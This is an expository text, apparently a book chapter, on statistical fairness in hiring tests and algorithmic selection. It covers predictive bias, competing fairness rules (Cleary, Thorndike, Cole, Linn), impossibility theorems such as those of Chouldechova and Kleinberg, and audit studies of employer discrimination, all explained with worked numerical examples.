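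Both the 2014 *Standards* and the *Principles* treat fairness as broader than predictive bias. In the *Standards*, fairness means responding to individual characteristics and testing conditions so that scores support valid interpretations for their intended uses. This applies to the whole process, including how an employer designs the test, gives it and explains the results. An applicant with poor eyesight who has to read small print can object that the test is unfair, even if the regression lines for every group in the firm are identical. The *Principles* describe fairness as a social concept with no single definition, so no statistic can settle whether a test is fair.

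Neither document requires equal results. According to the *Standards*, as quoted by NCME, differences between groups should bring "heightened scrutiny" for possible sources of bias but don't in themselves show that a use of a test is biased or unfair. If fewer people from group B pass a hiring test, the employer should investigate, and may find a confusing question, a test of skills the job doesn't need, or a real difference in training.

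Bias and fairness are still connected. Aguinis and Culpepper argue that selecting people when there is predictive bias violates fairness as equal treatment. Cleary more cautiously wrote that "biased" may suggest unfairness, particularly when the prediction is too low. Her caution makes sense for the unreliable test. To remove the overprediction, the firm would have to expect less of one applicant than another because of her group, even if both scored 55. Whether that is fair depends on the employer's rule for fair selection.

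### When the criterion is wrong

All these comparisons depend on a sound measure of performance. Hutchinson and Mitchell quote Robert Thorndike, another early writer on test fairness, who objected that the discussion had assumed this criterion was "a perfectly relevant, reliable and unbiased measure". A measure can fall short on any of these three qualities, with different consequences.

An unreliable criterion does the least harm. If supervisors' ratings vary at random, the points on the plot scatter further from the line, but the average rating at each test score stays the same, so the groups' lines don't move. The firm does need more data to locate the lines, and the test will look less useful than it is because its correlation with the ratings falls. Noise in the test scores, by contrast, separates the lines when the groups' averages differ.

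Prejudiced ratings are more serious because they can make a good test look bad or a bad one look good. Suppose the test score, the supervisor's rating and the true performance are the same number for each member of group A. Now take people from group B whose true performance is 60.

| Test scores in B | Ratings in B | Test score | Rating | What the employer would conclude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Accurate | 60 | 60 | No predictive bias |
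| Accurate | 5 points too low | 60 | 55 | The test overpredicts for B by 5 points |
| 5 points too low | Accurate | 55 | 60 | The test underpredicts for B by 5 points |
| 5 points too low | 5 points too low | 55 | 55 | No predictive bias |

In the second row, an employer who corrected the test by lowering its predictions for B would copy the supervisors' prejudice into it. In the last row, the employer would find nothing to correct, because the test and the supervisors underrate B equally. Hutchinson and Mitchell raise the same possibility about college admissions, where the SAT may overpredict black students' grades because the grades are even more biased against them than the test is. Regression lines can't show whether this is true, because they only compare one measure with the other.

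The criterion can also be irrelevant, or only partly relevant. Employers choose targets they can count as stand-ins for the performance they care about. Tippins, Oswald and McPhail (2021), in *Scientific, Legal, and Ethical Concerns About AI-Based Personnel Selection Tools*, list the usual targets for AI hiring tools, which include supervisors' ratings, sales figures, judgements about who is a "good" employee, and whether an applicant was referred for further consideration. A program that accurately predicts referrals predicts what recruiters will do, which may have little to do with how well the applicant would work. Sales figures are closer to the job, but if a firm gives its best territories to people from group A, a program that predicts sales will rate applicants from A higher because of territories they haven't yet been given.

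### Missing results for rejected applicants

Even a perfect measure of performance covers only the people who got the job. The lack of results for everyone else who applied can distort comparisons between groups and narrow the range of scores.

Suppose performance is the average of an applicant's test and interview scores, and that in both groups, people who score 60 on the test average 60 in the interview. Their performance would average 60 in both groups, so the test would have no predictive bias among applicants. But a manager who is wary of group B hires from it only people who interview very well, while hiring people from A whatever their interview score. Among those hired with a test score of 60, the people from B average 70 in the interview, and so 65 in performance, while the people from A average 60 in both. When the firm checks its records, it will find that the test underpredicts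 B's performance by five points. It may conclude that the test is too harsh on B, when the gap comes from the manager's stricter interview standard for B.

The distortion could also go the other way if the firm had lowered its interview standard for B to bring in more people from that group. The same test would then appear to overpredict for them. To interpret the lines, researchers therefore need to know how each person got the job. In their exchange with Oh and colleagues, Sackett and colleagues pointed out that published studies often don't report how the firms originally selected the employees who took the tests.

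### Tools that learn from past decisions

A machine-learning program trained on hiring records inherits all of these problems. Tippins and colleagues explain that developers fit such a program to one set of data and test it on another, often a held-back portion of the same records. This guards against a program that has only memorised its examples, but it can't detect an error that runs through the records, because the held-back portion contains the same error. Tippins and colleagues think that data quality will usually matter more than the choice of algorithm.

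Amazon's résumé tool, which favoured men, is the best-known example. Reuters reported in 2018 that the company's engineers began work on it in 2014 and trained it on résumés Amazon had received over ten years, most of them from men. The program learned to mark down résumés that contained the word "women's", for instance in the name of a club, and those of graduates from two women's colleges. The engineers made it ignore these terms but could not guarantee that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017.

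If Amazon's hiring program was meant to find people who resembled the company's past recruits, marking down résumés that mentioned a women's chess club was not a mistake, because few of those recruits would have belonged to one. The program could have done this job perfectly and still misjudged the women who applied. Reuters also reported that it often recommended unqualified people for many kinds of jobs. So it seems to have both misjudged women and judged applicants poorly in general, and making it neutral between men and women would have corrected only the first fault.

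*Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) studies how such errors affect a program when the truth is known. In its model, a firm uses a score to accept or reject people from an advantaged group and a disadvantaged one. Each person is either qualified or unqualified, but the firm learns from records that contain an earlier decision maker's mistakes. In one version, this decision maker recorded some qualified people in the disadvantaged group as unqualified.

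If a good hire gains the firm as much as a bad one loses it, the firm does best by accepting anyone who is at least 50 per cent likely to be qualified. Suppose its test is based on old records that miss a fifth of the qualified people in group B, whatever their score. If 60 of 100 applicants from B with the same score are qualified, records like these would count only 48 of them as qualified. The test would then put each applicant's chance of being qualified at 48 per cent, and the firm would reject all 100, even though it would have gained by hiring them.

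| | Qualified | Unqualified | Right decisions if the firm accepts all 100 | Right decisions if it rejects all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| According to the records | 48 | 52 | 48 | 52 |
| In fact | 60 | 40 | 60 | 40 |

A program that learned from these records would estimate the applicants' chances at 48 per cent and reject them all. Its developers would not see the misjudgement if they tested the program on more records of the same kind, because the estimate would match those records exactly and rejecting everyone would look like the better choice. Someone from B would need a true chance of 62.5 per cent to be accepted, compared with 50 per cent for someone from A. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that underestimates like this raise the bar for the disadvantaged group, leave it unchanged for the other group, and reduce the firm's payoff.

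The researchers also ran experiments on three data sets, two about credit and one about income, and deliberately introduced errors to compare the results with the original data. The effect of the errors depended on which fairness rule they imposed on the program. When they applied the program to the undistorted data, a rule requiring the same selection rate in both groups still held, but a rule that also depended on how many unqualified people the program accepted did not. In some cases, imposing a fairness rule increased the firm's payoff because it partly offset the errors in the records. The experiments can't show how often real records contain such errors, since the researchers chose the errors themselves.

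Records can also overstate how many people in the advantaged group are qualified. If an earlier manager recorded a fifth of the unqualified people in group A as qualified, a pool of 100 applicants with 40 qualified people would appear to have 52, and the program would accept all 100. The firm has a chance to discover this mistake, because supervisors will see the 60 unqualified people struggle at work. It has no such chance with the qualified people it rejected from group B. Liao and Naghizadeh regard errors of that kind as among the hardest to correct, since the firm never sees how the people it rejected would have done.

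The firm that rejected Ruth had once given every applicant a trial, so it had results for people it would normally have turned away. Without such a trial, collecting more of the same records would only reinforce the program's figure of 48 per cent.

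## Can an accurate selection rule be unfair?

Suppose a firm has corrected its records, and its test now predicts job performance equally well for everyone. The test has no predictive bias by Cleary's definition, but the firm still has to decide whom to hire. In the early 1970s several psychologists argued that an employer can use an unbiased test unfairly, and proposed rival rules for fair selection.

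### Rival rules for fair selection

The psychologist Robert Guion wrote in 1966 that discrimination is unfair when people with equal probabilities of success in a job have unequal probabilities of getting it. On this view, a firm should estimate each applicant's chance of success and apply the same cutoff to everyone. If one regression line fits two groups equally closely, that cutoff gives both groups the same pass mark.

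Robert Thorndike argued in 1971 that fairness depends on how employers use scores, and proposed that they select from each group in proportion to the number of its members who could do the job. If 50 per cent of one group and 80 per cent of another would succeed, the groups' selection rates should be in the ratio 50 to 80.

Nancy Cole thought fairness was owed mainly to applicants who could succeed, and in *Bias in Selection* she proposed that they should have the same chance of selection whichever group they belong to. In 1973 Robert Linn described, but did not advocate, a rule that the people a firm selects from each group should be equally likely to succeed. The simplest rule is to select the same percentage of each group.

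In one of Cole's examples, 100 minority and 400 majority applicants compete for 100 places. One regression line fits both groups, and test scores correlate at 0.5 with performance. The minority applicants average one standard deviation lower on the test but only half a standard deviation lower in performance. About 31 per cent of them could do the job, compared with 50 per cent of the majority. The table gives Cole's selection rates, along with figures calculated from the same assumptions for Linn's rule and for suitable applicants.

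| Rule | Minority selected | Majority selected | Suitable minority applicants selected | Suitable majority applicants selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linn: equal success among the selected | 3% | 24% | 8% | 37% |
| Same pass mark for all | 4.5% | 23.9% | 10% | 37% |
| Thorndike: in proportion to the suitable | 13.3% | 21.6% | 27% | 34% |
| Cole: equal chances for the suitable | 16.4% | 20.9% | 32% | 32% |
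| Equal selection rates | 20% | 20% | 38% | 31% |

When the firm uses the same pass mark for everyone, it treats applicants with equal scores equally, but a suitable majority applicant is more than three times as likely to get a place as a suitable minority applicant. Because the test is an imperfect guide to performance, minority applicants who would perform just as well as majority applicants score 0.75 standard deviations lower on average.

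The fairer-looking rules only slightly reduce the share of the firm's hires who succeed here. Of every 100 people it hires, about 76 will succeed with a single pass mark, 75 under Cole's rule and 74 with equal selection rates. But Cole's rule sets the minority pass mark 0.83 standard deviations lower, so some majority applicants lose places to people with poorer prospects and could make Guion's complaint. Cole thought that the rights of suitable applicants should often come first, especially in public institutions and where a failed appointment isn't too expensive.

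Her rule also changes who bears the burden of a poor test. If a test predicts performance less well for one group, Guion's approach typically makes it harder for that group's members to show that they are good enough, so the firm selects fewer of them. Under Cole's rule, the firm selects more of them, because it has to accept more people from the group to include the same share of its suitable members.

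### Petersen and Novick's critique

In 1976, Nancy Petersen and Melvin Novick pointed out that the rules proposed by Thorndike, Cole and Linn all dealt with success and selection. Each rule has a converse about failure and rejection that seems just as reasonable. For example, if suitable people should have equal chances of selection, then unsuitable people should presumably have equal chances of rejection.

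Suppose 100 people from group A and 100 from group B apply to a firm, and 60 from group A and 30 from group B are suitable. The firm's tool selects 80 per cent of the suitable people in each group, and 75 per cent of the people it selects are suitable.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable and selected | 48 | 24 |
| Suitable but rejected | 12 | 6 |
| Unsuitable but selected | 16 | 8 |
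| Unsuitable and rejected | 24 | 62 |

The tool satisfies three of the rules and none of their converses.

| Rule | A | B | Converse | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorndike: selected ÷ suitable | 1.07 | 1.07 | Rejected ÷ unsuitable | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Cole: suitable people selected | 80% | 80% | Unsuitable people rejected | 60% | 89% |
| Linn: selected people who are suitable | 75% | 75% | Rejected people who are unsuitable | 67% | 91% |
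| Equal selection rates | 64% | 32% | Equal rejection rates | 36% | 68% |

Thorndike's ratio is Cole's percentage divided by Linn's, so any tool that satisfies Cole's and Linn's rules also satisfies his. But employers seldom have such a tool. They usually have one test and can change only each group's pass mark, and in Cole's example each rule required different pass marks. According to Jinghua Liu and Neil Dorans, in a chapter on score interpretation, Petersen and Novick showed that the three rules agree on the pass marks only when the test predicts perfectly. Petersen and Novick concluded that the idea of parity between groups was "neither useful nor tenable".

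Some of the contradictions are easier to avoid than others. *Definition and measurement of selection bias* argues that Thorndike's rule conflicts with its converse because it compares ratios, and proposes comparing differences instead. In the example, the tool selects four more people from A than are suitable, and two more from B. It therefore rejects four fewer people from A than are unsuitable, and two fewer from B, so comparing differences gives the same result for selection and rejection.

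Liu and Dorans point out that to apply Thorndike's or Cole's rule, the firm needs to know how many of the people it rejected would have succeeded. It can check Linn's rule, but not its converse, from the records of its own staff. A firm could therefore adopt Linn's rule simply because it has the data to check it, although that rule did least for suitable minority applicants in Cole's example.

### Darlington's correlations

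Richard Darlington compared the rules in 1971 by expressing them as correlations. Suppose group membership has a correlation of 0.2 with job performance, and test scores have a correlation of 0.5 with performance. He asked how strongly group membership could correlate with scores on a fair test.

| Rule | Formula | Correlation allowed between group and test |
|---|---|---|
| Cleary: no predictive bias | 0.2 ÷ 0.5 | 0.4 |
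| Thorndike | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Cole | 0.2 × 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Equal selection rates | 0 | 0 |

If the groups are the same size, a correlation of 0.2 means that their average performance differs by 0.4 standard deviations. The four rules then allow gaps of 0.8, 0.4, 0.2 and 0 standard deviations on the test. Cleary's rule requires that, once the employer knows an applicant's score, her group adds nothing to the prediction of her performance. Cole's version requires that, among people who perform equally well, group and score are unrelated. (The match with the rules about selection is exact only if the variables follow a joint bell curve, as Hutchinson and Mitchell point out.)

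Cleary's and Cole's rules change in opposite directions as a test gets worse. If the test's correlation with performance falls from 0.5 to 0.25, Cleary's rule gives a group correlation of 0.8 instead of 0.4, while Cole's gives 0.05 instead of 0.1. At 0.15, Cleary's formula gives 1.33, which is impossible for a correlation, so no test that weak can satisfy it. With a perfect test, the first three rules all give 0.2. All three give zero when performance is unrelated to group.

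Thorndike's value always lies between Cleary's and Cole's, because it is the square root of their product. Darlington doubted that this middle value would settle anything, since a compromise "may end up satisfying nobody".

### The conflict returns

The dispute resumed in 2016, when journalists at ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. Black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that people with this label reoffended at similar rates whatever their race. ProPublica was using a rule related to Cole's, and Northpointe was using Linn's.

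Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed why both could be right. She used the records of 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, in which 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants had reoffended. When base rates differ, a tool whose high-risk label is equally reliable for both groups has to make errors at different rates for the two groups.

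The tool that selected 64 people from A and 32 from B shows the same thing. Let *p* be the base rate of suitable people in a group, and let *s* be the share of them whom the tool selects. Let *v* be the share of selected people who are suitable. Out of *N* applicants, the tool selects *Nps* suitable people. For each of them it also selects (1 − *v*)/*v* unsuitable people, so it selects *Nps*(1 − *v*)/*v* unsuitable people in all. Dividing by the number of unsuitable applicants, *N*(1 − *p*), gives Chouldechova's formula:

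share of unsuitable people selected = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *v*) / *v*] × *s*

The tool wrongly selects 40 per cent of the unsuitable people in group A (1.5 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.40) but only 11 per cent of those in group B (0.43 × ⅓ × 0.8 = 0.11). If the firm keeps *v* and *s* equal across the groups, these error rates must differ whenever *p* does.

The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal, although the firm would still need a tool that performs equally well for both groups. It also disappears if the tool never selects anyone unsuitable, because *v* is then 1 and the error rate is zero in both groups.

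Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions. The first is that scores are calibrated within each group, so that, for example, 70 per cent of people with a score of 0.7 are suitable in both A and B. The second is that suitable people have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that unsuitable people do too.

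Calibration means that a group's scores add up to the number of suitable people in it. If suitable people average *y* and unsuitable people average *x*, then *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*, and so:

*x* = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × (1 − *y*)

If suitable people's scores average 0.7 in both groups, unsuitable people's scores must average 0.45 in A and about 0.13 in B. Both averages can match across the groups only if the base rates are equal or if prediction is perfect, with every suitable person scoring 1 and every unsuitable person scoring 0. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem covers any way of assigning scores, so it also applies to a panel of fair-minded interviewers.

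### A tool that judges both groups equally well

The firm's tool judges group B better than group A, since it selects the same share of suitable people from each group but far fewer unsuitable people from B. When base rates differ, any imperfect tool that satisfies both Cole's and Linn's rules must judge one group better than the other. The firm might instead use a tool that selects 80 per cent of suitable people and 20 per cent of unsuitable people in each group.

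| | First tool, A | First tool, B | Second tool, A | Second tool, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suitable people selected | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Unsuitable people selected | 40% | 11% | 20% | 20% |
| Selected people who are suitable | 75% | 75% | 86% | 63% |
| Selection rate | 64% | 32% | 56% | 38% |

The two tools are almost equally accurate, making 158 and 160 correct decisions out of 200. The second has the same error rates in both groups, but being selected is stronger evidence of suitability in A than in B. Ruth's work sample was a test of this kind, since a pass was stronger evidence of ability for applicants from A than for those from B.

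Most tests don't sort people so neatly, because ability is a matter of degree. Heesen and Romeijn start from a 2008 result by Borsboom and colleagues, who showed that two fairness requirements for selection generally conflict when groups differ in ability. The first is that a person's chance of selection should depend only on her ability, and the second is that error rates should be equal across groups. If group B has a lower average ability, a larger share of its suitable members will be only just good enough, so a noisy test will wrongly reject a larger share of them, even if it gives people of the same ability the same chance.

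*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) suggests avoiding the theorem by requiring only calibration of the scores and only equal error rates of the decisions based on them. The second tool can meet both requirements. In group A, it could give 0.86 to everyone it selects and 0.27 to everyone it rejects, and in group B it could give 0.63 and 0.10. These scores are calibrated, and a single cutoff of 0.5 produces the equal error rates in the table. But the firm has to let scores depend on group, and the selections still violate Linn's rule.

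### Are any of these measures conditions of fairness?

In *Fairness in machine learning*, Robert Long (2020) argues against equal false positive rates as a measure of fairness. In the hiring example, the firm could equalise the rates by selecting 28 unsuitable people from B instead of eight. Even if it also selected all 30 suitable people from B, only 52 per cent of those it hired from that group would be able to do the job. It would have to accept applicants from B with poorer prospects than some applicants it rejected from A.

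Hedden (2021) goes further in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, arguing that none of eleven statistical criteria, including those of Thorndike, Cole and Linn, is necessary for a prediction to be fair, except perhaps calibration. He imagines people who each hold a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads. Suppose 20 of them are in room A, 12 with coins marked 0.75 and eight with coins marked 0.125. Another 20 are in room B, ten with coins marked 0.6 and ten with coins marked 0.4. An algorithm reads each coin and predicts heads if the number is above 0.5. The expected number of heads is ten in each room.

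| Expected result | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| People whose coin lands heads, correctly predicted | 90% | 60% |
| People whose coin lands tails, wrongly predicted | 30% | 40% |
| Heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |
| People predicted to get heads | 60% | 50% |
| All predictions that are wrong | 20% | 40% |

The algorithm fails every criterion except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Yet nobody could make better predictions, and it treats nobody differently because of their room. Hedden concludes that unequal error rates can't in themselves make a prediction unfair. He allows that unequal error rates may be evidence of unfairness, and that people can use a fair prediction to make an unfair decision.

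In *People are not coins*, Hertweck (2023) summarises a reply she wrote with Viganò, Heitz and Loi. The algorithm uses each coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas hiring tools predict how one person will do from how similar people have done. They argue that these two kinds of prediction differ morally, so a measure that is unnecessary for coins may still be necessary for people. An applicant whom a firm rejects because similar people did badly has a complaint that no coin holder has.

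Their reply is stronger for some tools than for others. A work sample comes close to reading the coin, while a program that scores Ruth by her group and postcode doesn't. Hedden could answer that the program's fault is its crude evidence, and that the unequal error rates are only a symptom. If so, an employer would have good reason to examine the error rates, but could not correct the fault just by making them equal.

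Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, challenges the common view that calibration is valuable because it makes a score "mean the same thing" in every group. Hu objects that everyone belongs to many groups. Suppose 50 applicants from group A and 50 from group B score 0.6, and 30 in each group are suitable. Half the applicants in each group are changing careers, and only 10 of those 25 are suitable, compared with 20 of the other 25. The score is calibrated for A and B, but a career changer from B has a 60 per cent chance of being suitable when judged as a member of B and a 40 per cent chance when judged as a career changer. Calibration doesn't determine which figure is right. Only a perfect predictor could be calibrated for every group, because for any other predictor someone could define a group containing only the people it got wrong.

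A calibrated score can also be almost useless. If 30 per cent of group B are suitable, a tool that gives everyone in B a score of 0.3 is perfectly calibrated for that group. A firm that hired only people with scores above 0.5 would then reject every suitable person in B without assessing them individually. So calibration can't be enough for fairness, even if it is necessary.

### Fairness as a choice of values

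Other writers think the choice between measures depends on what is at stake. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that equal false positive rates matter most when a court decides whether to detain someone, because each false positive is a person detained for no good reason. For a screening test that leads only to a second look, it may matter more that the test misses the same share of true cases in each group.

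In hiring, a false positive is an unsuitable person who gets a job. With the first tool, unsuitable people in group A are hired more than three times as often as those in group B. Those in B could complain about this, but they had a weak claim to the job. Suitable people whom the firm rejects have a stronger complaint, which is the main argument for Cole's rule. But a bad hire can also harm the applicant, who may give up another job and then fail, and this is a reason to care about Linn's rule.

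Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose a more general principle, that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have the same statistical prospects, whatever their group. If suitability justifies getting a job, the principle supports Cole's rule and its converse. If effort justifies it, and members of B have had to make more effort to become suitable, the principle supports a different rule. People who agree about all the numbers can still disagree about what justifies getting a job.

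Psychologists in the 1970s reached a similar position. In *A comparison of three models for determining test fairness*, a report for the US aviation authorities, Lewis (1978) concluded that the choice of model "must remain a subjective one" based on the testing agency's goals and federal guidelines. Darlington wanted employers to state their values as a number, *k*, for how much predicted performance they would give up to select someone from a particular group. Petersen and Novick proposed that employers assign a value to each outcome and choose the rule with the highest expected value.

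Each rule corresponds to a value of Darlington's *k*. In Cole's example, using the same pass mark for everyone gives a *k* of zero. Thorndike's rule gives minority applicants an advantage of 0.34 standard deviations of predicted performance, Cole's gives them 0.42, and equal selection rates give them 0.5. Linn's rule gives the majority an advantage of 0.09. An employer who chose a rule because it sounded fair might be surprised by the size or direction of the preference.

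But a *k* can misrepresent the reason for a preference. Cole argued that suitable people had a right to equal chances, not that a minority applicant was worth more to the firm. Someone who believes in such a right may not be willing to trade it against other goals. The utility approach makes the trade visible, but it depends on a trade being acceptable.

### Validity and diversity in hiring

Employers face a tension between selecting the people with the best predicted performance and selecting a diverse group. Some tests that predict performance well also show large gaps between groups, so relying on them tends to lower the selection-rate ratio. The firm's first tool, for instance, had a ratio of 0.5, below the four fifths that American regulators use as a rule of thumb.

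A second measure can ease the tension. Suppose a test correlates 0.5 with performance and the groups' average scores differ by one standard deviation, while a questionnaire about how applicants work correlates 0.3 with performance and has a gap of 0.2 standard deviations. Suppose also that scores on the two are unrelated within each group. The firm can combine them with different weights.

| Weight on test : weight on questionnaire | Correlation with performance | Gap between groups |
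|---|---|---|
| Test only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 : 3 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| 1 : 1 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| 1 : 3 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Questionnaire only | 0.30 | 0.20 |

A firm that uses only the test can increase validity and narrow the gap by adding the questionnaire. The 5 : 3 mixture predicts performance best, and after that the firm can narrow the gap further only by giving up some validity. Moving to equal weights reduces the gap by about a tenth with almost no loss of validity, while halving the gap lowers validity by about a quarter. Psychologists call a mixture Pareto-optimal if no other mixture would improve validity or the gap without worsening the other. Calculations can identify these mixtures, but the employer has to choose among them.

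An employer can also keep the same test but change how it compares the scores. From 1981, the US Employment Service ranked job seekers by percentile within their own ethnic group, a practice called race-norming. Employers then saw the same score for a minority applicant at the 80th percentile of her group and a majority applicant at the 80th percentile of his, even if his raw score was much higher. This tends to equalise selection rates, but it treats equal raw scores differently when applicants belong to different groups. Hutchinson and Mitchell report that the service introduced race-norming without public debate, that it became highly controversial, and that Congress banned it in 1991.

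Equal selection rates do not guarantee fair treatment of individuals. Ferrara describes a model that favours a group on one feature and penalises it on another, so the two biases cancel out in the final rates. A firm might penalise women for career breaks and favour them for their answers about teamwork, yet hire equal shares of men and women. A woman who had taken a career break and disliked teamwork would still lose out because of her sex. Ferrara therefore proposes checking whether a second program can guess people's group from the reasons behind their scores.

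### When fairness and accuracy improve together

The tension assumes that the firm is already making good use of accurate information. If it isn't, a fairness rule can improve its hiring.

*On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance* (Emelianov, Gast and colleagues, 2020) studies an employer whose estimates are noisier for one group than for another. Suppose merit averages 60 in both groups, with a standard deviation of 10. The reliability of the scores is 0.8 for group A and 0.25 for group B, and the employer hires everyone who scores above 80 without adjusting for this difference. About 4 per cent of A and 16 per cent of B are hired, because the noise produces more extreme scores in B. The average merit of those hired is about 70. If the employer hires the same number of people but takes the same proportion of each group, the average rises to about 72.

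Equal selection rates help here because they limit the damage from the noise. But an employer who shrank each score according to its reliability would hire mostly from A and do better still, with an average of about 73. Applicants from B would then lose out because the firm had measured them badly. Better interviews for B would make the scores more accurate and improve the prospects of its strongest members.

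The case is clearer when records are distorted. Liao and Naghizadeh found that Cole's rule, like equal selection rates, can be robust to errors in the records of who was qualified. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 people with high scores, 60 of them qualified, and 100 with low scores, 20 of them qualified. As in the earlier example, a past manager's records miss a fifth of the qualified people in B, whatever their score.

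| | Qualified, high scores | Qualified, low scores | Share of qualified people with high scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, in fact and on record | 60 | 20 | 75% |
| B, on record | 48 | 16 | 75% |
| B, in fact | 60 | 20 | 75% |

A firm that hires anyone more likely than not to be qualified will take the high scorers from A and nobody from B. Cole's rule would require it to select 75 per cent of the qualified people in B as well, which it can do by hiring B's high scorers. Most of these hires are in fact qualified, so fairness and accuracy don't conflict here, although the firm's records would wrongly suggest that they do.

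The rule works because the manager's errors were equally common at every score, so the people still recorded as qualified are a representative sample of those who really are. The same errors mislead a firm that tries to equalise the share of unqualified people it selects. If it hired the high scorers from both groups, its records would show it selecting 33 per cent of the unqualified people in A and 38 per cent of those in B, although the true figure is 33 per cent in both. To equalise the recorded figures, it would have to turn away some qualified people from B.

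If the records were accurate and only 48 of B's high scorers were qualified, perhaps because their schools had taught them less, Cole's rule would still require the firm to hire all 100, and the loss would be real. The employer would see the same records in both situations, and could find out which one it was in only by trying out some of the people it would otherwise reject.

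## What do audits of hiring decisions and tools show?

Researchers test hiring in three main ways. In an application experiment, they send employers matched fake applications that differ only in a detail such as the applicant's name, and count the replies. In a validation study, they compare applicants' scores with how well they later did the job. In a selection-rate audit, they compare the share of each group that an employer hired.

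A recruiter can pass any one of these tests and fail another. Suppose the harsh, erratic and partial recruiters, who each scored everybody ten points wrong, now assess a large pool. Merit averages 60 in both group A and group B, with a standard deviation of 10, and each recruiter hires everyone they score above 60. A fourth recruiter scores people correctly, but works in a town where group B applicants average only 50. The groups are the same size, and job performance equals merit.

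| Recruiter | Result of matched fake applications | Correlation between scores and performance | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh | No gap | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Erratic | No gap on average | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Partial | Gap in favour of A | 0.71 | 0.19 |
| Accurate, where the groups differ | No gap | 1.00 | 0.32 |

The application experiment detects the partial recruiter but not the harsh one, who turns away two thirds of the applicants worth more than 60. The correlations don't distinguish the erratic recruiter from the partial one. If a researcher calculated them within each group, the partial recruiter would get a perfect 1.00 in both, because adding or subtracting the same ten points doesn't change the order of candidates within a group. Comparing the groups' regression lines, as Cleary did, would reveal the fault. The selection-rate audit flags both the partial recruiter and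 the accurate one, although the accurate recruiter's low ratio comes from a real difference in merit.

### Fake applications to 108 companies

For *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 fake applications to 108 large American companies between October 2019 and April 2021. They picked up to 125 entry-level vacancies at each company, all in different counties, and tried to send each vacancy four pairs of applications. One applicant in each pair had a distinctively white name and the other a distinctively Black one. A first name counted as distinctive if more than 90 per cent of the people who had it were of one race. They assigned age, sex, education and work history at random, so these could not explain a large average difference in how employers responded to Black and white applicants.

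Within 30 days, the companies tried to contact 25.1 per cent of the white applicants and 23.0 per cent of the Black ones. The gap was 2.1 percentage points, so white applicants were about 9 per cent more likely to be contacted. Earlier American experiments usually found larger proportional gaps, and one review concluded that white applicants typically got 36 per cent more replies. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may discriminate less. Applicants in their experiment also got more replies overall, so a gap of two points is proportionally smaller.

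The researchers wanted to measure unequal treatment "however motivated", so a company that disliked Black applicants and one that held false beliefs about them would look the same in their data.

Men and women got equally many replies on average, but some companies favoured men and others favoured women. The gap had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across companies. *Getting a Foot in the Door* (Park and Oh, 2025) found a similar pattern across 37 American experiments from 1990 to 2022, which used 243,202 fake applications in total. There was no significant gender gap overall, but the treatment of men and women varied by occupation, so the national average doesn't show how employers treat women in a particular line of work.

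The average racial gap across all 108 companies is measured much more precisely than the gap at any one company. With about 500 applications from each race and a reply rate near 24 per cent, chance alone would give a company's measured gap a standard deviation of about 2.7 points if the replies were independent. The real gaps have a standard deviation of only about 1.9 points across companies. Kline and colleagues therefore used the other companies' results to adjust each company's figure, much as a firm can shrink a candidate's interview score towards the average. They identified 23 companies as discriminating against Black applicants, using a standard by which about one of the 23 should be a false alarm. The most biased fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that Black applicants lost.

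Racial gaps were smaller at more profitable companies, as Becker's theory predicts. They were also much smaller at companies that handled recruitment centrally, so good management might partly explain both patterns.

### Grading employers without misjudging them

The same economists later named the companies and graded 97 of them in *A Discrimination Report Card* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2024). They treated a wrong ranking as four times as bad as a right one was good. If *p* is the probability that company X is more biased than company Y, ranking X below Y is therefore worthwhile only if *p* is greater than 4 × (1 − *p*), which means above 80 per cent. Otherwise the two should get the same grade.

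The grading rule produced only three grades. White applicants got 24 per cent more replies than Black applicants at companies with the worst grade, and 3 per cent more at companies with the best. Only two companies received the worst grade, and the researchers expected that they had ranked about 3.9 per cent of all pairs of companies in the wrong order.

They then took each company's industry into account, since industry explains about half of the variation in racial gaps. This raised the correlation between the grades and the companies' true order from 0.21 to 0.46, and the number of companies with the worst grade rose to nine. But a company can now get a worse grade partly because its competitors discriminate. A recruiter makes the same inference when he uses the average of Ruth's group to judge her. The grades become more accurate overall, but a company that had treated its applicants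 fairly could make the same complaint that Ruth did.

### What fake applicants can't reveal

Fake applicants never start work, so these experiments measure how employers treat applicants, not the quality of the people they hire. IZA World of Labor's *Correspondence testing studies* adds that the experiments cover only the first stage of hiring, not pay or promotion, and only employers who recruit through formal advertisements. A company that replies to everyone equally might still discriminate against Black applicants after the interview.

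The result can also depend on how strong the fake applicants look. An employer who finds résumés from group B harder to read tends, as in the earlier example, to rate B's strong applicants below equally strong ones from A, and its weak applicants above equally weak ones. Researchers would therefore conclude that he favoured A if they sent only strong applications, and B if they sent only weak ones. Kline and colleagues accept that their experiment could miss bias against people with qualifications different from those they invented.

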